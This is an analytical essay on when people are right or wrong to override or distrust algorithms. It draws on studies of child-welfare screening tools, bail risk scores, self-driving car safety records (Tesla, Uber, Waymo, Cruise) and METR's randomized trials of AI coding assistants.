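Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone calls the county's hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, a worker decides whether the county should investigate. The tool uses records of the family's contact with child welfare, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioral health services to predict whether the county will place each child outside the home and whether someone will report the child again. It turns each prediction into a score from 1 to 20, and the worker sees the highest score for any child in the family. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

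After the launch, the county discovered that some scores were wrong because database queries had sometimes returned zeros in place of a family's real history. Most displayed scores were still equal or close to the correct ones, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment. For 11,802 reports where the worker had a real choice, they compared the score she saw with the correct one.

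Workers did not rely on the displayed score alone, because they investigated families with similar displayed scores at different rates depending on the correct score. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. Investigators then accepted more than half of the first group for services, compared with 15% of the second. When the screen wrongly showed that dropping a case required a supervisor's approval, workers investigated 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all cases with that flag.

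This doesn't mean the workers noticed the fault. They had heard the call, they could look up the family's correct history, and many had learned the job before there was a score, so even a worker who never looked at the score would have investigated more of the families whose correct scores were high.

De-Arteaga and her co-authors have evidence that not all workers ignored the tool. Among families whose correct placement score was 18 or more, the share investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it, while the overall share stayed at around 45%. But within this group, workers investigated at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. That makes it hard to see how the displayed scores caused the rise. In a follow-up study with the same title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) suggest that the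 tool's arrival may have led workers to pay more attention to families' histories in general.

The follow-up also found that the fault did not affect families at random. When the displayed score was too low, the odds that workers would investigate were about 1.7 times as high as for comparable families with the same correct score, displayed accurately. If workers had only been correcting the error, the odds for the two groups would at most have been equal. Investigators also accepted a larger share of the underestimated families for services, so these families were probably at higher risk in ways that the correct score missed. The natural experiment is therefore better evidence of workers' use of other information than of their ability to detect a broken algorithm.

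There is less evidence about scores that were too high. In the follow-up data, only 41 cases wrongly carried the flag that required a supervisor's approval. Workers seemed to investigate these cases more often than similar ones without the flag, and investigators seemed less likely to find that the families needed services. Fogliato and colleagues read this as a hint of automation bias, though 41 cases are too few to be sure. If the bias is real, it appeared where disagreeing with the tool took extra effort.

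### What the score leaves out

Workers' discretion also affected the racial gap in investigations. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the team's earlier study of the Allegheny tool with corrected data from the county. It compares the workers' decisions with a rule of investigating every child the tool labeled high-risk.

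| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The title of the original paper credits workers with reducing disparities, but the gap hardly changed when the tool arrived. More accurately, workers prevented the gap from widening as it would have under the tool alone. The rule in the last row would also have led to more investigations overall, which might exaggerate the difference. But Fogliato and colleagues held the number of investigations constant and still found a gap of 15 points for the tool alone, compared with 9 for workers using it. Workers responded to high scores in much the same way whatever the child's race, so the smaller gap came from the other things they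 considered.

A smaller gap isn't necessarily better for children. If the score were a good measure of danger, the workers might have been leaving some Black children unprotected. Cheng and her colleagues first found that the tool alone would have been more accurate than the workers, at 51.0% to 46.5%. With the corrected data, the workers were more accurate, at 50.4% to 48.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show which is more accurate.

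They also doubt that this kind of accuracy is the right way to judge the workers. It was measured by how well decisions matched the outcomes the tool predicts, and the workers they studied did not accept those outcomes as the test of a good decision. Grading workers this way, they write, is like evaluating a player "at a game they are not actually playing". The outcomes also depend partly on the decisions, because the county is more likely to remove a child from home if it investigates the family.

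Workers' most important information is often what the caller has just said. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied a Colorado county's similar tool, which predicts whether the agency will place a child in foster care within two years. The tool relies mostly on the family's past contact with the agency and doesn't use the current allegation. A child with no history may therefore get a low score even when the caller clearly describes sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. Another child may get a high score because of a long history, even though the new report describes nothing that counts as abuse or neglect.

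Grimon and Mills ran a randomized trial with 4,681 children. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. They could see the tool's risk scores only for a random set of households. They were free to disregard the score, and noted it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. Over the following months, children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046).

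The teams achieved this without investigating more families or more of the children with high scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score left them with less work piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed.

The trial shows that workers with the tool did better than workers without it, so a team that refused to look at the score would have made a serious mistake. It doesn't directly show that the overrides helped. To test that, Grimon and Mills would have needed a group of families for whom the algorithm decided alone, which was neither legal nor practical. They estimate that the algorithm alone would probably have done worse than workers who could consult it, but that estimate depends on modeling, and the trial's main health result is barely statistically significant.

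### Judges who override a bail algorithm

The case against overrides is much stronger for bail judges. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained one algorithm to predict how defendants would behave and another to predict what judges would decide. They concluded that a key problem was that judges treated noise as signal. According to Fogliato and colleagues, simulations of this kind raised hopes that risk scores would sharply reduce jailing. But courts that adopted the scores rarely saw such reductions, largely because judges varied so much in whether they followed the scores. The judges' overrides either lost most of the benefit or reflected information that the simulations left out.

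When officials override a risk score, it is hard to tell whether they are showing algorithm aversion or warranted skepticism. *The Selective Labels Problem* illustrates why with bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if a judge releases him. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them (15%) miss a hearing or are arrested again. An algorithm would also have released 80, including 70 of the same people, 7 of whom missed a hearing or were arrested again. The other 10 were in jail, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. The algorithm's rate would be 7 in 80 (about 9%) if none of them had missed a hearing or been arrested again, and 17 in 80 (about 21%) if all of them had. Looking at released defendants with the same scores doesn't solve the problem, because the judge may have jailed those 10 for good reasons that aren't in the data.

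In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court and of being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

For each judge, the researchers calculated

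effect of discretion = *M*<sub>judge</sub> − *M*<sub>algorithm</sub>

where *M*<sub>judge</sub> is the misconduct rate among the defendants she released, and *M*<sub>algorithm</sub> is the rate if the court had released the same share of defendants in order of their risk scores. Keeping the share the same means that a judge doesn't look bad merely for being more lenient than the algorithm's designers. A positive number means that she picked the wrong people.

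To estimate *M*<sub>algorithm</sub>, the researchers relied on the court assigning judges to cases almost at random. If one judge had released everybody below a certain risk score, her cases would show how all such defendants behave, including those her colleagues would have jailed. Some judges came close to this. For defendants below the cutoff, the researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They then did the same for other cutoffs. Without the random assignment, they could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm, a range found by assuming the best and then the worst about every jailed defendant.

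With it, they estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, the figures Sunstein and Gaffe cite. On average, discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of judges did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people, though that estimate has a standard error of 14 points. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more robust. At least 87% still did worse when the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made the assumption most favorable to judges about everyone else.

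Angelova and her co-authors also point out that the court could have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants by releasing everyone. They estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if released, compared with 15.9% of those the judges did release. This reflects very badly on the judges' ability to choose whom to release, but releasing everyone would still increase the total amount of misconduct. The judges released 83% of defendants, so there was misconduct in about 13 of every 100 cases. Releasing everyone would raise that to nearly 15.

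Other goals don't seem to explain the judges' results. The law required them to consider only the risk of misconduct. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have smaller racial disparities, so the others weren't generally giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

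### Good and bad private information

The better judges overrode the algorithm at least as often as the worse ones, and both groups used the information available to it in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues modeled each group's decisions from that shared information and estimated how well the judges would have done by following the model. The better judges did better than their model and the worse judges did worse than theirs, so using private information improved the better judges' decisions and harmed the others'.

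The researchers have suggestive evidence about what this information was. The weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more willing to release people whom court staff had marked with aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. They also overreacted to shocking cases. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

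A judge may have information that the algorithm lacks and still make the decision worse by overriding the score. Private information justifies an override only if it predicts the outcome and the official gives it roughly the right weight.

I think a good part of the difference between the two fields comes from whether officials had information that the algorithm lacked. The judges in this city generally decided before the hearing, from a report that listed the risk scores, the facts behind them and a few other facts. The hearings were held by video and usually lasted under five minutes. So the judges worked from nearly the same recorded facts as the algorithm, and Dawes knew of no expert who had beaten a formula when both used the same facts. The child welfare workers had heard an allegation that, in Colorado at least, was not included in the algorithm's data.

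The studies also measured different things. The Allegheny studies did not compare individual workers with a correctly functioning score. Such a comparison might show that a minority of workers made most of the useful overrides there too.

The judges' overrides were mostly mistakes, but they don't necessarily show algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because a judge could hardly have worked out from her own cases whether she was doing better or worse than the score. Even with all 37,855 cases, the researchers say their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to show how each one performed. Still, a reasonable judge who knew that nine in ten of her colleagues were doing worse than the score should have become much more reluctant to override it. Neither experience nor a law degree predicted who was in the top tenth. The only background that mattered was police work, and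 former officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

Experts can also underuse a score that they have good professional reason to take seriously. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists AI predictions and found that they put too little weight on the predictions relative to their own readings. According to Angelova and colleagues, the predictions didn't improve the radiologists' accuracy on average unless the radiologists also had contextual information. This is surprising because someone who knows how reliable a prediction is can ignore it when it isn't useful, so having it shouldn't make her decisions worse and should sometimes improve them. Someone who doesn't know how reliable it is, or how much it repeats what she has already seen, can easily do worse with it.

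### Overriding to look skilled

Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, offers an explanation that doesn't assume this kind of error. In his model, a worker predicts which of two outcomes will happen. The worker is either high-skill (more accurate than the algorithm) or low-skill (less accurate). He knows which he is, but his manager doesn't. The manager sees the algorithm's prediction, the worker's prediction and the outcome, then judges how likely the worker is to be high-skill. The worker wants the manager to judge that likelihood to be as high as possible.

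The firm would do best if low-skill workers followed the algorithm and high-skill workers followed their own judgment. But then any override would prove that a worker was high-skill, so every low-skill worker would start overriding the algorithm too. In equilibrium, low-skill workers therefore override it some of the time, even though they know it is better than they are.

To see how strong the effect can be, suppose that half of workers are high-skill and right 80% of the time, the rest are right 60% of the time, and the algorithm is right 70% of the time. Suppose also that the workers' errors are independent of the algorithm's. When a low-skill worker disagrees with the algorithm, the algorithm is right 61% of the time. In the model's solution, he still overrides it in about 89% of these cases. The table shows how likely the manager then thinks the worker is to be high-skill.

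| | Prediction turns out right | Prediction turns out wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worker overrode the algorithm | 60% | 36% |
| Worker agreed with the algorithm | 55% | 30% |

Overriding looks better than agreeing in both columns, by just enough to offset the greater chance of being wrong. This makes the firm's predictions less accurate. They would be right 75% of the time if everyone used the algorithm efficiently, but in equilibrium they are right about 71% of the time, barely more often than the algorithm alone. Workers in the model have no reason to misreport what they think when there is no algorithm to override.

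Weitzner suggests that reputation might explain some of the bail results, though he accepts that judges could be making mistakes. His model fits one odd feature of the data, that the better and worse judges looked much alike. With the numbers above, high-skill workers override the algorithm in 38% of all cases and low-skill workers in 41%. But a wish to look skilled doesn't explain why judges would jail more people after a shocking case that had nothing to do with them. The model also assumes that the manager always learns the outcome, but a court doesn't learn what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

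Concern about blame can also push officials the other way. In McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, a judge suffers an extra penalty if she releases someone against the algorithm's advice and he then commits a crime. Let *c*<sub>1</sub> be the cost of jailing someone who would have behaved, *c*<sub>2</sub> the cost of releasing someone who doesn't, and *d* the extra penalty. When the algorithm recommends detention, she releases a defendant only if his risk, given everything she knows, is at most

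*c*<sub>1</sub> / (*c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub> + *d*)

If *c*<sub>1</sub> is 1 and *c*<sub>2</sub> is 4, a judge with no fear of blame releases any defendant with a risk of up to 20%. If *d* is 5, a judge who fears blame releases only those with a risk of up to 10%. She therefore jails a defendant whose risk she puts at 15%, even though she thinks the case for releasing him is stronger.

Albright studied Kentucky bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%, which fits the idea that it protected judges from blame if something went wrong. Officials may follow a score too little if they worry more about seeming replaceable, or too much if they worry more about being blamed.

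### Never finding out

An official who cares only about making the right decision can still fail to learn whether the algorithm is better than she is. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models someone who supervises a machine through a long series of high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. She revises her opinion of the machine as she sees whether it was right, but she can see this only when she acts. If the machine recommends a biopsy and the doctor decides against it, there is no tissue to examine, and in the model she learns nothing from the case.

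The selective-labels problem affects the person making the decision as well as the researcher studying her. Because each decision matters so much, she does what seems best for the patient instead of experimenting to test the machine. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that she may then remain undecided forever, regularly overruling the machine but never ignoring it completely. She may also come to believe that the machine is better when it isn't. So the model doesn't always justify doubting the machine, and it gives equal reason to question the confidence of someone who has stopped overruling it. ESMT Berlin wrote in its announcement of the work, *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), that systematic overriding "may not necessarily stem from algorithm aversion".

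Bail judges get similarly lopsided feedback. A judge who releases someone against the algorithm's advice may hear about it if he is arrested again, but if she jails someone the algorithm would have released, she cannot find out that she was wrong. Judging by the rates that Angelova and colleagues report, slightly more than half of the overrides in the city they studied were decisions to jail someone the algorithm would have released. Child welfare workers have a milder version of the problem, since a family they decide not to investigate may never come to their attention again.

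Both models explain how an override can be reasonable for the official, but it can still harm the person being judged. A low-skill worker who defies the algorithm to protect his job is acting rationally, but if he works in a court, a defendant may go to jail as a result. A judge who has never seen evidence against her harsh overrides isn't being irrational either, but some of the people she jails would have come back to court if released. To change the worker's behavior, the court would have to stop rewarding disagreement for its own sake, while the judge needs evidence she can't collect alone, such as a comparison across many judges who see similar defendants.

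## Self-driving cars and the charge of robophobia

*Robophobia*, a law review article by Andrew Keane Woods, treats wariness of bail algorithms and of self-driving cars as forms of one bias. Around 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and few of those deaths make the news. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a pedestrian near Phoenix, and the governor of Arizona shut the program down. Woods notes that crashes involving human drivers killed 1,010 people in Arizona that year, and the governor announced no change of policy in response.

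Woods thinks people should ask whether an algorithm "outperforms current methods used to accomplish a task", but they ask whether it has flaws instead. He adds that this mistake often harms others, since someone who insists on driving when a safer autonomous car is available also endangers everyone he passes.

He sometimes goes further than his own test. He thinks there is a case for allowing cars that are 20% worse than human drivers if wide use would soon make them many times better. That could be good policy, but it gives an individual passenger no reason to get in. She would be taking extra risk today to benefit later passengers, so declining would not be a mistake about safety.

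Woods also makes three concessions. If self-driving cars reduced deaths overall but increased them for one group, policymakers might reasonably reject the cars. People can reasonably resist even a helpful algorithm if it gives its owner too much power. People also sometimes trust machines too much, and he wants to correct that bias too. He still concludes that none of this justifies the general hostility he sees. His case therefore depends heavily on whether the cars were safer when people were refusing them.

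### Tesla's seven-to-one figure

As evidence of safety, Woods cited a 2018 Tesla report. Tesla counted one "accident or crash-like event" per 3.34 million miles driven with its driver-assistance system on. The national average was one crash per 492,000 miles. Woods concluded that Tesla's semi-autonomous cars had "seven times fewer crashes" than cars driven entirely by humans. He admitted in a footnote that a new car of similar value would be the best comparison, but he had no figures for one.

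The same Tesla report included a better comparison group, Teslas whose drivers were not using the system. They had one such event per 1.92 million miles, which made them look almost four times as safe as the average car. The system can't explain that difference, but the cars were newer than average, and people who buy an expensive new car may differ from other drivers in age, habits and where they live.

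That leaves Teslas with the system off crashing about 1.7 times as often as Teslas with it on. The type of road could explain much of this gap, because drivers used the system mainly on freeways, where cars crash less often per mile than on city streets. The robotaxi company Waymo advises against judging its cars by national averages, because crash rates vary widely from place to place.

Tesla also used data from its cars, while the national figure covers only crashes that police recorded, and about a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Another mismatch worked against Tesla. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is one crash per 540,000 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 304,000 miles. Tesla counted how often its own cars crashed, so it should have compared itself with the national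 rate per crashed vehicle, but the 492,000 in its report appears to be miles per crash. Correcting that error would make Tesla look better, so nobody can tell from these numbers how a fair comparison would have come out.

Even a fair comparison would have measured a human and a machine together, because Tesla's system needed a driver to supervise it. The driver could prevent some of its crashes or switch it off before a difficult stretch of road. Later in the article, Woods suggests that such a combination may be less safe than a human driving alone. If so, drivers had good reason to distrust the kind of system his main statistic was based on.

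His Uber example has a similar problem, because it compares deaths without comparing miles. The US has about one road death per 80 million miles driven. Uber's test cars had driven only a few million miles, and over 3 million miles we would expect human drivers to cause about 0.04 deaths. One death is too few to establish a rate, but it doesn't suggest that the cars were safer. Woods also repeats an early police statement that no driver could have avoided the crash, but police later concluded that Uber's test driver could have avoided it if she had been watching the road.

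Woods needed to show that people were rejecting a safer alternative, and his figures don't show that. The public may still have been biased, since most frightened drivers had probably never thought about accident rates rather than counts.

### Waymo's crash record

Much better evidence now exists for Waymo, which Google's parent company owns. Its taxis have nobody in the driver's seat, although remote staff can advise cars in unusual situations. In June, Waymo (2026) published results up to the end of March, covering more than 220 million driverless miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

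| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% |

Waymo's researchers built the human benchmark from police-recorded crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas. They left out freeways, gave more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most, and counted crashed vehicles on both sides, whoever was at fault. They also raised the human injury rate because people don't report every injury crash. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 73% instead of 82%.

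The method comes from peer-reviewed papers. The largest covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

Newer cars don't explain the gap between Waymo and human drivers. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. Those figures imply that the newer human-driven cars had about a fifth fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general, a much smaller reduction than Waymo's.

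The benchmark is still an average that includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Someone choosing between driving and taking a Waymo should compare Waymo with her own driving, but Waymo says nobody has good mileage data for sober, attentive drivers. She would need to be in fewer than a fifth as many injury crashes as the average driver to match Waymo's rate. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night.

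Researchers outside the company have reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group. The researchers took crash reports that companies filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and trivial incidents, and kept crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

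The results varied by city. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though from a small sample. Waymo reports one of its largest reductions in San Francisco, with 90% fewer injury crashes. The two results cover different years and different kinds of crash, so they can both be right, but San Franciscans have less reason for enthusiasm if their main concern is minor damage rather than injury.

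### Closed lanes and school buses

All these comparisons concern crashes, and Waymo's own exclude freeways. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure, and another appeared to try to get around a police traffic break. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions at the construction site. Waymo also suspended freeway driving in its other markets. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls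 On The Same Day* that later that month the company recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over how they handled closed freeway lanes and police hand signals.

Woods would presumably ask how often human drivers enter closed lanes, a fair question that the department's public statement didn't answer. But Waymo had no published freeway comparison in its favor either, and officials had seen the problem return after an attempted fix. A person could refuse a freeway ride in November and still trust the same car on city streets. Lee and See would call that high specificity, because the person's trust depended on the particular job the car was doing.

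The repeated failures also weaken one of Woods's reasons for leniency, which is that engineers can correct a robot more easily than a person. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. In November 2026 federal regulators opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the software update. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing, so a crash rate would miss the problem, but a parent at a bus stop could still reasonably worry about it.

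### Who is willing to ride

Fear has declined since Uber's and Tesla's early crashes, but it remains common. In 2017, the motoring organization AAA found that 78% of Americans were afraid to ride in a self-driving car (Gajanan, 2017, *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds*). By 2025 the figure was 61% (InsideEVs). In a University of Texas at Austin survey of 8,567 people, about a quarter said they would feel comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car.

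Few people can base their opinion of driverless cars on experience. In the United States, 5% of people say they have ridden in one, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026). The share was no higher in a survey of 1,280 people in Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates: only 5% had recently used a driverless car service, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

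Woods cites a study suggesting that self-driving cars would have to be 90% safer than human drivers before the public accepted them. Waymo has passed that mark for serious injuries, though not for every kind of injury, and most Americans are still uneasy. Some of them may not know the figures, but others have concerns that better crash figures won't address. In the Texas survey, the share who felt comfortable fell from 25% to 16% when the ride included strangers, which has little to do with how well the car drives. In 2021 survey data described by HealthDay, 85% of Americans expected driverless vehicles to put drivers out of work. Someone could avoid robotaxis for that reason and still accept every number in Waymo's table.

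We can't tell from the surveys how many people are wrong, partly because many of the questions are about self-driving cars in general, and Waymo's record is a poor guide to other companies' cars. The case is clearer if a woman in Phoenix takes an ordinary taxi instead of a Waymo because she thinks the taxi is less likely to crash. On the best current evidence, she is mistaken. If she has seen that evidence and believes it, yet still picks the taxi for safety, her choice is close to algorithm aversion in the strict sense. As Woods points out, other people also bear the risk.

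### Distrusting the company

A person can also think well of a self-driving car but badly of the company that runs it. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. State officials said Cruise had shown them video only up to the first stop and hadn't told them about the dragging. Cruise said it had shown them the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise found that employees had tried to play the whole video over a bad internet connection, and none of them had pointed out the dragging. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report.

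The dragging gave people reason to distrust the car, which had failed to recognize that a person was underneath it. Engineers could try to fix that failure, and outsiders could test for it. Cruise's conduct afterwards also gave people reason to distrust everything the company reported about its cars, including any evidence of a fix. A San Franciscan could therefore reasonably refuse to ride with Cruise that winter without having an opinion about whether machines drive better than people.

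Outsiders couldn't calculate Cruise's crash rate, so it couldn't have settled the matter. IIHS attributes 50 police-reportable crashes between 2021 and 2024 to Cruise vehicles and 10 to those of Zoox, another robotaxi company. But federal rules don't require companies to publish their mileage, and Cruise and Zoox, unlike Waymo, didn't publish theirs. Woods proposes that licensing offices approve robot drivers by default unless someone makes a case for humans. Under such a rule, a company could benefit from withholding its mileage, because the crash rate calculated from it might count against the company.

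Believing Waymo's results also requires some trust in Waymo, since IIHS used the company's mileage figures. But even if Waymo had claimed twice as many miles as it drove, its cars would still have had about 64% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. To erase the advantage, the company would have to have overstated its mileage more than fivefold. The law requires Waymo to report crashes, and anyone can download the list of cases it counted. So someone who distrusts Waymo can still believe that its cars rarely injure people on city streets.

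### When the evidence arrived

In 2024, Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers covering 7.1 million driverless miles, followed in 2025 by one covering 56.7 million. The table shows estimates of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distances. The injury estimates use Waymo's latest benchmarks, while those for deaths use the cruder national average of one death per 80 million miles.

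| Driverless miles studied | Publication year | Injury crashes expected | Serious-injury crashes expected | Deaths expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.1 million | 2024 | 28 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| 56.7 million | 2025 | 222 | 13 | 0.7 |
| 220.6 million | 2026 | 863 | 51 | 2.8 |

The 2024 study covered enough driving to reveal a large difference in injuries of any kind, but not enough to reveal one in serious injuries. Human drivers would have been expected to have only 1.6 serious crashes, so they would have had none about one time in five by luck. Someone who mainly feared being badly hurt had good reason to wait for more data. By March 2026, Waymo's cars had been in about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have been in about 50, so a lack of data no longer gave that person a good reason to avoid city rides in Phoenix.

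She still couldn't be sure about deaths. Waymo doesn't report them separately because its cars have driven too few miles. At the human rate, 2.8 deaths would be expected over that distance, so cars no safer than human drivers would still have about a one-in-sixteen chance of having none. The large drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely, but this evidence is indirect.

Good evidence can also go out of date or stop applying. Waymo's totals combine many versions of its software, though it replaces them less often than language model companies replace theirs. Its comparison also comes from cities without significant snow. During Waymo's first winter in a snowy city, a passenger would have much less evidence to rely on than a passenger in Phoenix, where the cars have driven millions of miles on similar streets.

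## Doubting chatbots and coding assistants that keep changing

The admissions model in the 2015 experiments was a fixed formula. Anyone could see how many percentiles off its forecasts were, and it would have made the same forecasts a year later. Chatbots and coding assistants use language models, whose mistakes are harder to notice because a false answer can read as smoothly as a true one. A model can also do one task very well and a similar one badly, and companies release new versions every few months. Waymo's crash record became more convincing as its cars drove more miles, but a year's experience with a chatbot may mostly be with models the company has since replaced.

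### Developers who felt faster

A randomized trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, suggests that a programmer who complained in early 2025 that AI coding assistants slowed her down could well have been right. Such a complaint can look like algorithm aversion because many programmers like these assistants.

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The projects averaged over a million lines of code. One developer, Domenic, worked on an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. The developers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, the researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI.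 When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were then among the best models.

The developers completed 246 tasks, and the researchers estimated

*S* = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time without AI] − 1

so a negative number means that AI saved time.

| | Change in completion time |
| --- | --- |
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
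| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured change | +19% |

The confidence interval for the measured change runs from +2% to +39%, so the slowdown may have been small, but a saving of 20% is well outside the interval. The developers were reasonably good at judging time in general, as their forecasts for individual tasks correlated about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. They misjudged the difference AI made, which they never observed directly because nobody did the same task twice.

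Checking and discarding the AI's work probably explains part of the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. For illustration, suppose a developer can write a piece of code in 30 minutes. Getting a draft from the AI takes 5 minutes and reviewing it takes 10, and if the draft is no good she writes the code herself. If 44% of drafts are usable, she needs

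5 + 10 + 0.56 × 30 ≈ 32 minutes

on average, slightly more than without AI. If 80% are usable, she needs only 21. In this example, a fairly modest improvement in the model turns a slowdown into a large saving.

Developers in the trial lost more time on tasks they knew well, and Becker and colleagues say that people working on small new projects or unfamiliar code might have gained a lot. A beginner who cited the trial as a reason to avoid AI would have been overgeneralizing.

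Some developers said that working with AI took less effort. That is a good reason to like an assistant, perhaps even a slow one, but it doesn't show that a colleague who wants to finish sooner is wrong to work without it.

### A second trial, with better models

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18% and the new developers' time by 4%. Both confidence intervals include zero, so neither group clearly gained. Still, the estimate for the returning developers is far from the 19% slowdown in the first trial.

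METR thinks the real savings were larger, because some developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing such work. If developers hold back the tasks where AI helps most, results from the remaining tasks will understate its value.

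This argument depends on developers knowing which tasks those are, although in the first trial they were wrong about whether AI saved them time. The argument is still plausible, because developers could overestimate AI in general and be right that it helps more with some tasks than others. In a progress report, METR (2026) concluded that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial had become unreliable.

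Users' own estimates are a poor substitute for measurement. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. The researchers looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. The researchers could inspect public work by two of them, and were confident that both had exaggerated.

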